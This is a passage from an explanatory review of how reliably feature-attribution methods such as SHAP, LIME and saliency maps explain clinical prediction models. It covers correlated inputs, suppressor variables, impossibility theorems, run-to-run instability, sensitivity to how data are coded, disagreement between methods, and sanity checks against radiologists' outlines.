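A smaller model shows how this happens. Suppose a model has two standardised, normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.8, but its output equals the first input and doesn't use the second. The patient scores 1 on both. If SHAP breaks the correlation, it attributes 1 to the first input and 0 to the second. If it keeps the correlation, it attributes 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, because a score of 1 on the second input raises the expected value of the first from 0 to 0.8.

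Some researchers concluded that this ambiguity made Shapley values unsuitable for explaining models. Chen and colleagues replied that each version suits a different purpose. When they reset loan applicants' top-ranked inputs to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much further if the ranking came from the version that breaks the correlation between inputs, which they call "true to the model". In a search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, the version that keeps the correlation, called "true to the data", found more of the right genes because it spread credit among related ones. This version can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on an input its makers deliberately left out, such as race.

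A nurse who wants to know why an alarm went off needs a list of the inputs the model actually relied on. But to produce that list, the software has to run the model on combinations of values that no patient has. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how many of these artificial cases can lie outside the training data, where the model had no examples to learn from.

Suppose two liver enzymes are always either both normal or both high in a hospital's patients, with equal numbers of each. One model uses only the first enzyme and another uses only the second, and both give a risk of 0 when the enzymes are normal and 1 when they are high. The models therefore give the same risk for every patient. For a patient with high enzymes, though, SHAP assigns 0.5 to whichever enzyme the model uses and 0 to the other. Both attributions are faithful to their models, but the difference between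 them doesn't correspond to a different prediction for any patient the hospital will see.

SHAP can also miss an input that a model uses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model in which one input had a SHAP value of zero for every case that could occur, even though the output varied with that input across those cases. They chose the model's outputs for impossible cases to cancel the input's effect in the SHAP calculation.

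Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about interchangeable inputs. If two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same for both and always put one input above the other. The proof takes four lines and a computer has checked it. They propose averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie. A tie fairly describes two enzymes that carry the same information, but it no longer describes the one model the hospital uses.

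### Credit for an input unrelated to the disease

An input can improve predictions without being related to the outcome. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

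To put invented numbers on this, let normal systolic pressure be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the disease depend only on how far the reading is above normal:

$$\text{score}=\text{pressure}-\big(100+\tfrac12\,\text{age}\big).$$

The reference patients have an average age of 60 and an average pressure of 130.

| Patient (invented example) | Pressure | Score | SHAP value for pressure | SHAP value for age |
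|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years old | 150 | 10 | +20 | −10 |
| 40 years old | 130 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

The disease is equally common at every age. Both patients are 10 points above normal for their age, and the model correctly gives them the same score. But the older patient's feature-importance list makes old age look protective, while the younger patient's list makes being 40 look like the only cause for concern.

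Such an input can receive a large weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, only the first of two inputs carries any signal, but the same noise affects both. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the input that says nothing about the outcome has slightly more weight than the one that does.

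SHAP assigns importance to suppressors whether it breaks or keeps the correlation, and so do LIME and gradient-based methods. Haufe and colleagues point out that interpretable models, such as linear and additive ones, also give suppressors non-zero weights, and that interpreting those weights correctly requires knowing how the inputs and the outcome are related. Still, someone who sees the whole blood-pressure formula has a better chance of working out why it includes age than someone who sees only "age: −10".

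Whether it is a mistake to credit age depends on what the attribution is meant to show. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines an important input as one that is statistically associated with the outcome, which rules out age. It also notes that a suppressor becomes informative once the other input is known. A list that includes age is therefore right if it is meant to show what the model needs, but wrong if it is meant to show what is linked to the disease. The list would pass a common test of faithfulness, because removing age would make the predictions worse.

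This weakens the hope that clinicians can catch a bad prediction by noticing reasons that make no medical sense. A doctor who overruled the model because it counted old age as protective would be rejecting a sound prediction. Haufe and colleagues recommend methods that relate each input separately to the model's output. In the example, such a method would assign age zero importance, because the score does not vary with age across the population. The explanation would then not mislead the doctor by listing old age as protective, but it also would not show that the model adjusts for age.

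### When the deciding input gets zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have criticised SHAP on different grounds since 2023. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| | Second input is 0 | Second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input is 1 | 1 | 1 |

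In one case, both inputs are 1, and the first input's value alone guarantees an output of 1. Yet if all four input combinations are equally common, SHAP gives the first input an attribution of 0 and the second 0.25.

The zero comes from two effects that cancel. With neither input known, the expected output is 0.75, and learning that the first input is 1 raises it by 0.25. But if the second input is already known to be 1, the expected output is 1.25, and learning that the first is also 1 lowers it by 0.25. Zero is the correct average of these effects, but a reader who takes it to mean that the first input is irrelevant will be wrong about this model.

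In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that their examples are too simple. The later paper by Létoffé and colleagues includes smooth models with continuous inputs that behave in the same way. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is true, but their examples don't show how often doctors would meet such a case.

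In *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), the critics keep Shapley's rule but change the score it divides among the inputs. A group of inputs scores 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first input in the table then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as they should. On eleven datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under the old and new scores, using a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on one dataset and 0 on another. They see essentially no correlation between the old and new scores, which is too strong a claim for the dataset that averaged 0.84. Disagreement between the two lists also doesn't show which would be more useful to a doctor.

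The new scores also require someone to decide when two risk estimates count as the same. For the old patient with high lactate in the sepsis example, a normal lactate would change the estimate by 0.35 and a younger age would change it by 0.25. If the hospital ignores changes up to 0.20, both findings are needed to guarantee the prediction and each gets a score of 0.5. If it ignores changes up to 0.30, lactate gets 1 and age gets 0.

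### What the model would do if an input changed

Readers often take a positive share to mean that increasing the input would raise the predicted risk. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, for example, says that a positive SHAP value means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". Blair Bilodeau and co-workers showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that this inference can be no better than a guess.

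The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete means that the shares add up to the prediction minus the starting value, as Lundberg and Lee required. Linear means that when a model adds up one curve per input, each input's share depends only on its own curve. The theorem also assumes that the model could behave one way near the patient and another way further off, as a neural network can. Finally, it assumes that some reference patients lie outside the range of changes in question.

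Now take any rule that looks at the shares and answers yes or no to a question about the model, such as whether slightly lower lactate would lower the predicted risk. Let $\mathrm{Sens}$ be the rule's lowest chance of saying yes for any model where the true answer is yes, and $\mathrm{Spec}$ its lowest chance of saying no for any model where the true answer is no. Then

$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}.$$

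A rule based on the explanation that is guaranteed to detect at least 90% of the yes cases can therefore guarantee to identify no more than 10% of the no cases. Someone who ignored the explanation and said yes at random nine times out of ten would do just as well.

Two invented models with lactate as their only input show why. All the reference patients have a lactate of 1, and the patient in question has a lactate of 4.

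| Lactate (mmol/L) | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference patients) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 (the patient) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Completeness requires lactate's share to be 0.35 in both models. But slightly lowering lactate reduces the estimate in model A and raises it in model B. Model B could have learned this dip in its curve from hospitals that treat patients more aggressively above a certain value, which is how Chang and colleagues explained the dips in their blood-pressure curves. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each curve.

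This worst-case result shows that a doctor can't determine from the list alone which kind of model produced it. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads doctors about half the models in hospitals, and many real models may behave more like A than B.

Running the model once more with lactate set to 3.5, the kind of query that Babic and colleagues suggest, would settle the matter. Bilodeau and co-workers conclude that once the question is defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. A broader question takes more runs. Suppose a doctor asks whether any plausible change in the blood test results would bring a patient below the alarm threshold, and 5% of the plausible changes would. Sixty random tries would find at least one such change with probability $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

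### What would happen to the patient

Lowering a patient's lactate might not help the patient, even if lowering the recorded value would lower the model's estimate. Suppose half the patients on a ward have a severe infection, which raises their lactate, and 40% of them die. The others have normal lactate, and 10% of them die. A model that uses only lactate correctly predicts a risk of 0.40 for the infected patients and 0.10 for the others. With normal lactate as the baseline, the attribution to high lactate is 0.30, the difference between the two predictions.

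Now suppose a drug clears lactate from the blood but leaves the infection alone. The model's estimate for the infected patients drops to 0.10, but 40% of them still die. The share of 0.30 was exactly right about the model, but lowering lactate only made the estimate falsely reassuring.

In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates $P(\text{death}\mid\text{lactate normal})$, which is 0.10. A doctor choosing a treatment needs $P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{lactate normal}))$, the death rate if doctors made every patient's lactate normal. On this ward it would be 0.25, the same as without the drug. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call the version of SHAP that breaks correlations "interventional", and Chen and colleagues write it with the same $do$. That intervention changes the numbers that go into the model, not the patient's treatment.

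Some researchers have used explanations of intensive-care models to look for treatments, but Haufe and colleagues warn against this. The features listed in an explanation may include symptoms, and treating them leaves the disease unchanged. They may also include suppressors, such as age in the blood-pressure example. Doctors need a trial or a well-supported causal analysis to find out whether lowering lactate saves lives, however the shares are calculated.

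### Questions that attributions can answer

The impossibility results assume that the model could be almost anything, so a hospital that knows more about its model can learn more from an explanation. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's share by the difference between the patient's value and the reference average gives that feature's coefficient. In the lactate example, 0.3 divided by 1.5 and −0.2 divided by −1 both give 0.2, so the two conflicting lists imply the same model response to lactate.

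For an additive model, SHAP gives the height of each curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average height among the reference patients:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\big[f_j(X_j)\big].$$

This is exact, but it describes only one point on the curve. A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict at another lactate value needs the full curve.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how simple a model must be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that the prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate the few cases that affect the patient's SHAP values and predict anything elsewhere. It is uninformative even for additive models if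 their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. For example, a tree that applies at most three yes-or-no tests to each patient can give at most eight different predictions, so one patient's SHAP values restrict what it can predict for others. An explanation can be informative in this sense and still not answer the doctor's question.

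Anchors, a different kind of explanation, can pass this test even for trees of unlimited depth. An anchor is a rule such as "whenever lactate is above 4 and age is above 70, the model raises an alarm". If the rule holds without exception, the doctor knows what the model will do for every patient the rule covers. Günther and colleagues show that this certainty disappears if the rule holds for only, say, 95% of such cases, because the doctor then can't tell which patients are the exceptions.

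Developers often average the size of an input's SHAP values over many patients and remove the input if the average is small. The constructed model whose SHAP values were zero for every real case shows that this is unsafe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the practice is sound if developers shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. A small average then guarantees that removing the input will have little effect on the predictions, even when the standard software only approximates the SHAP values. A large average doesn't guarantee that the model needs the input. If a model averages the two liver enzymes that always agree, both get sizeable scores, although the hospital could drop either one without changing any real patient's prediction.

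## Do explanations survive small changes and repeated runs?

A nurse who opens the same chart twice within an hour may find different lists of reasons next to almost the same risk estimate. A new blood pressure reading may have changed the input slightly, or the software may have drawn different random samples. If the lists are months apart, the hospital may have started recording age in bands instead of years, or the supplier may have switched from LIME to SHAP. Whether the change is a fault depends on its cause. If the model and the patient's data are exactly the same, the model calculated the risk in the same way both times, so the difference must come from the explanation software.

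### Small changes in the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, that would alter the saliency map but not the label. They found such changes for three methods, including the slope maps of Simonyan and colleagues. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the bright area of the map moved to a cloud above the truck, although the network still classified the photograph as a trailer truck.

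Ghorbani and colleagues chose these changes to disrupt the explanations as much as possible. For comparison, they also raised or lowered every pixel's value at random by the same small amount. After these random changes, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The map kept its overall shape, though, so someone who only noted the general area would have seen much the same picture.

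The difference between chosen and random changes comes from curvature. A saliency map consists of slopes, which are the same everywhere on a flat surface but vary from place to place on a curved one. If $S$ is the network's score, $x$ the image and $\delta$ the small change, then

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never changes.

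In the simplest curved model, the network multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve. How much the slopes change depends on how far the total moves. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and each pixel changes by $\varepsilon$. If all the changes push the total the same way, it moves by $100\varepsilon$. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out and the total typically moves by about $\varepsilon$. For a table with 16 inputs and weights of 0.25, the total moves by $4\varepsilon$ in the first case and typically by about $\varepsilon$ in the second. Deliberately chosen changes therefore have more effect as the number of inputs grows, but random changes don't. This fits another of Ghorbani and colleagues' results, that maps for very small images were harder to disturb.

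In this simple model, all the slopes change in the same proportion, so the map keeps its pattern. The output of a network with several layers can curve more in some directions than in others, which can move the bright area of the map.

A sharp bend can have the same effect in a model of clinical data. Suppose the model outputs the larger of two scores, one for lactate and one for blood pressure, and a second reading raises the blood pressure score by 0.02.

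| Invented example | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate score | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Blood pressure score | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Model's output | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Slope for lactate / blood pressure | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SHAP value for lactate / blood pressure (starting from 0) | 1.010 / 1.000 | 1.005 / 1.015 |

The stability ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. It is about 71 (1.41/0.02) for the slopes and about 0.8 (0.016/0.02) for the SHAP values. SHAP is far steadier by this measure, but the top reason switches from lactate to blood pressure in both explanations.

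Both explanations are correct, because the model did switch from one score to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues defend saliency maps similarly, arguing that each map correctly describes the network's slopes at its own image and that the fragility lies in the network. This is a good defence of the method's faithfulness, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, who sees only one of the two lists and can't tell that a trivial change would have reversed it.

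Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the change that most altered the explanation relative to the size of the change. On simple two-dimensional data, LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring points when the model was a linear classifier, but very different ones when it was a small neural network. When the researchers instead added random noise to images of handwritten digits, the network's confidence barely changed but the explanations still varied considerably, most of all for LIME and for a method that covers up parts of the image.

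Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than from changes to the input. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it generates a new set of altered copies of the input each time it runs. Suppose two runs on the same patient's unchanged data produce explanations that differ by 0.01. If a researcher changes the input by 0.001 between runs, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input will be around 10 even if the input change had no effect. To measure the effect of the input alone, the researcher has to use the same random draws in both runs.

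No method has been clearly the steadiest on medical data. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) calculated the ratio for 100 patients from each of two datasets. The average for heart disease was 0.16 with LIME and 1.76 with SHAP, but the averages for thyroid cancer recurrence were close, at 1.65 with LIME and 1.97 with SHAP. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reported the opposite order on simple models whose workings were known. SHAP was the steadiest by this ratio and LIME appeared the least robust, although LIME's explanations were the most accurate.

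Such comparisons also depend on units. SHAP values for a risk model are usually in units of probability, while LIME's coefficients are slopes. Multiplying every number in an explanation by ten makes its ratio ten times larger, so unless researchers first put the methods on a common scale, the ratio is more useful for comparing one method on two models than for comparing two methods.

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody adjusts a patient's blood results to confuse an explanation, so a search for the worst case greatly overstates the danger in a hospital. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) separate malicious changes from ordinary ones in *Beyond single-model XAI*. They move each number in a record about 5% of the way towards a typical record from a similar group. If the patient's heart rate is 100 and the typical one is 120, the altered copy gets 101. They discard copies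 that change the model's prediction and measure how well the rankings agree for the rest. This test is closer to what happens on a ward. A hospital could improve on it by comparing the explanations for two laboratory measurements of the same blood sample, since the difference between them is real measurement error.

Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also make LIME or SHAP produce misleading explanations.

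Developers can make explanations steadier by using smoother models. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that if a model's output changes only gradually near a patient, several explanation methods, including SHAP, are guaranteed a certain level of stability there. Another option is to average. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting slopes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its stability ratio, and that of a variant of LIME, can't exceed

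$$L=\frac{\text{steepest slope of the model}}{2\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. The limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and doubling the noise halves it. But with more noise the average takes in cases that resemble the patient less, so the explanation becomes steadier partly by describing this patient less closely.

### Running the software again

Hwang and colleagues measured how often SHAP's random sampling changes the list of important features for the same case and model by running it repeatedly on four datasets. Two come from lending and one from a census survey. The fourth covers 392 women of Pima Indian heritage and has eight inputs, such as glucose and age, for predicting diabetes. They trained five types of model and explained each test case five times, drawing a new set of 100 reference cases for each run. This gave ten pairs of lists to compare for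 each case and model.

For each pair, they took the three highest-ranked inputs from both lists, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the distance

$$D=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose the top three inputs are lactate, age and creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) in one run, and lactate, heart rate and platelets in another. The two lists contain five different inputs and share one, so the distance is $1-\tfrac15=0.8$. It would be 0.5 if they shared two inputs, 0 if they shared all three and 1 if they shared none. The order within the top three doesn't affect the distance.

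To judge which distances were large, Hwang and colleagues calculated the average distance between two independent, slight shuffles of the same ranking. For eight inputs, their mildest shuffling gives about 0.3, so any change in which inputs make the top three exceeds it. On the diabetes data, this happened in up to 30% of comparisons. The highest rate was for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, and it reached 49% on one of the lending datasets.

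The first reason on the list was much steadier than the other two. With FT-Transformer on the diabetes data, the input that was most important on average came first in about 96 to 97% of runs. On the lending dataset with the 49% rate, it came first in only 70%. A nurse might be able to rely on the first reason but not the third, and a hospital would have to check this with its own model and patients.

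The SHAP values themselves changed little, and the share of comparisons that exceeded Hwang and colleagues' limit for numerical change rounded to zero. The order can still change because several inputs may have nearly equal values, as lactate and blood pressure did in the invented example, so a tiny change can reorder them. A stability test that measures only changes in the values would miss this. A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable list either. On the less stable lending dataset, lists for very high or very low predicted risks sometimes varied more than those for risks near 50%.

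For models built from decision trees, such as random forests, exact algorithms can calculate SHAP values without randomly sampling groups of inputs. If they use the same reference patients, they will produce the same values on every run.

This removes the noise only if the reference patients stay the same. In the diabetes experiment, one of the two SHAP estimators already had a large enough budget to cover all 256 groups of inputs. Its lists still varied because each run drew a different set of 100 reference patients from the 313 in the training data. A supplier can easily use the same set every time, and should, but must still choose which patients to include.

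Making SHAP more repeatable can make it less accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing random reference cases with a small number of averaged ones greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the lending data, 89% of the lists made with averaged cases had a different top three from the list calculated using all the training cases as reference cases, compared with 6% of those made with random cases. A hospital that tested only for repeatability would have preferred the averaged cases.

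Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the lists vary. In one of their set-ups, explaining 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or just under ten seconds each. At that speed, five runs for one patient would take about 48 seconds. That is practical for an occasional alert, but software that updates every patient's list every few minutes would need much more computing power.

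On the smaller datasets, including the diabetes one, retraining the models with different random seeds generally changed the lists more than rerunning SHAP did. These changes aren't necessarily errors, since the new model may really rely on different inputs. A hospital that updates its model should therefore repeat its stability tests, even if the new version predicts just as well.

### Recording the same fact differently

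Someone has to decide how to code a patient's data before a model can use them. Age, for example, can be a number of years or one of a few bands. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band. He did this in six ways, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than about 41.

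Patel explained the same 120 people under every coding. He also reran LIME and SHAP on the original records to see how much their values for age varied when nothing had changed. SHAP's value for age moved by more than this noise under all six codings, typically 2.4 to 59 times as much. LIME's value moved by more than its noise under only two codings, both with three bands.

This doesn't make LIME more reliable than SHAP. On a common scale, LIME's noise was about five times SHAP's, so a change in LIME's value had to be larger to stand out. The factor of 59 represents a typical change of about two percentage points in predicted probability, and it is large only because SHAP's noise was so small.

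The rankings barely changed. The typical person's top three inputs stayed the same under every coding, and the typical correlation between the old and new rankings was never below 0.979. The model's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and at most 5.8% of people received a different prediction. However, the coding did change how much age appeared to contribute, which matters to anyone who needs that amount and not just the top three inputs.

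Patel shows that the SHAP values are correct here. The values for the banded ages exactly match those of the original model when the ages of both the person and the reference cases are rounded. If the model treats a 40-year-old as 29, a faithful explanation must also use 29.

An earlier study, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), found larger effects on rankings. Where age had been the most important input, putting it into bands often moved it down by three to five places. For one person, using twelve bands of equal width moved age from first place to fifth. The study used newer census data and a different type of model from Patel's. Patel's figures also describe the typical person, so they could miss large shifts for a minority.

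The same thing can happen to a laboratory result, although census records can't show how large the effects would be in a hospital. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of sepsis for each mmol/L of lactate, and the reference average is 1.5. A patient with a lactate of 3.9 gets a SHAP value of 0.48. If the hospital starts sending the model 3 for every result between 2 and 4, and the reference average stays the same, the SHAP value drops to 0.30. A nurse who saw "lactate 3.9" beside it couldn't tell why, so the screen should show the lactate value the model received.

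### Choosing another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. They were concerned when two methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They did not expect the numbers to match, since the methods use different units.

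Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four non-medical datasets: a table of defendants, a table of loan applicants, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random noise can't explain much of the disagreement among the methods.

For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in opposite directions for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top eleven words in the same position. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression on both tabular datasets, and it was sometimes stronger on the loan data, which had twenty inputs, than on the defendant data, which had seven.

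Results for the photographs were more mixed. LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important regions when both used the same large patches of the image. But two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation (0.001). Agreement therefore depends partly on how finely an explanation divides the input.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each mmol/L of lactate and 0.02 for each year of age. The reference patients average 1.5 mmol/L of lactate and 60 years of age. A new patient is 80 years old and has a lactate of 1.5 mmol/L.

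| Invented example | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| SHAP value | 0 | 0.4 |

Lactate ranks first by slope because one more unit of lactate would raise the output more than one more year of age. SHAP ranks age first because this patient's lactate is average but their age is not. Consistent with this explanation, Krishna and colleagues found that plain slopes agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes, but both disagreed with methods that also use the input's value.

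A hospital could deal with such disagreements by choosing the method that answers its clinicians' question, but the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied mostly chose on other grounds. In a second study, 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. When SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, they chose it about two thirds of the time. Of those who had met such conflicts in their own work, half described personal rules of thumb for handling them, and more than a third had no clear method.

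When explanations disagree, choosing between them by intuition is especially risky in medicine, because a developer may discard the only one that reveals the model's reliance on a shortcut. Clinicians won't know the explanations disagreed, because their screen shows only one list of important features.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce conflict between explanation methods by training models on which the methods agree. Vascotto and colleagues instead average the explanations of three different types of model, which lowers the importance assigned to inputs on which the models conflict. But the average no longer describes the model that produced the patient's risk estimate. Agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because two methods can make the same mistake. To detect shared mistakes, researchers need a model whose workings they already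 know.

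## Tests against a known answer

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong. To detect this, researchers need cases where they know, at least approximately, what a model relies on. They have created such cases by erasing what a network learned, having experts mark the right answer, planting a false cue in the training data, and deleting inputs from patients' records.

### Erasing what the network learned

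A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained network.

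Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. It averages the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the blank. After the network's weights were wiped, the positive and negative values were unrelated to the original ones, but the map still showed the outline of a bird because of the multiplication. If four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the blank image is black, the first two get zero whatever the weights are. A map that shows only the size of the values can therefore look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

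Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

A method that fails these tests can't help anyone find faults in a model, because it would draw much the same map for a model with different faults or none. Passing proves far less, because even software that drew random blotches determined by the weights would always pass.

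Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the network's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. Five methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided Backpropagation also passed on both, contrary to the 2018 result, while plain gradient maps failed on collapsed lungs. The outcome evidently depends on the images and the pass mark. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that it also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. A hospital can't assume that a method which passed on photographs will pass on its own X-ray model.

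### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

XRAI, one of the methods that failed on both diseases, matched radiologists' outlines better than any other method. Arun and colleagues scored how well each map separated the pixels inside an outline from those outside, with 1 as a perfect score. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519. They also averaged all the outlines in the data used to develop the networks and applied this average to every patient. It scored 0.465, higher than the other seven methods. A map can therefore score well without using the patient's image, by highlighting the places where pneumonia usually occurs. A network trained on the outlines scored 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for locating disease.

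*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and others drew a second set to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM, the best of the seven methods, overlapped the reference outlines 26.6% less than the second set did. The hottest point on its map fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the second group of radiologists chose. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, with 76.2% less overlap for lung lesions, but it beat the radiologists by 56.1% on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

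The maps do no better on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked its core.

These results show that doctors shouldn't use the maps to locate disease, but not that the maps misdescribe the networks. Saporta and colleagues point out that a mismatch could come from a faithful map of a network that uses a shortcut, from an unfaithful map of a sound network, or from faults in both. They call the second case the "nightmare scenario", because a bad map might lead a hospital to reject a good model. A study of glaucoma, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, suggests that the mismatch sometimes comes from the model.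 For eyes with glaucoma, the maps agreed with medical criteria on images from the networks' own dataset, but not on images from elsewhere, where the networks were also less accurate.

A network whose map is exact can help separate these causes. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. The patch scores are the map, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The average AUC for the ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. The table shows how often the map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

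| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM, ordinary network | Patch scores, MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

An unfaithful map can't explain the 0.269 for enlarged hearts. Wienholt and colleagues observe that radiologists outline the whole heart, while maps typically highlight only the edges that most affect the network's output. Patch size may also account for part of the gap. So even a faithful map of a sound network can miss the outline, a possibility Saporta and colleagues don't mention.

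MedicalPatchNet is the clearest case of an image explanation that is faithful by construction, but only for whole patches. It doesn't show what mattered within a patch, and it can't isolate a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's contrast settings. Wienholt and colleagues also trained two prototype networks on the same X-rays with default settings. One barely did better than chance and the other worked for only a few findings, which adds to Grote's doubts about this alternative for X-rays.

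### Better explanations for some surgeons than for others

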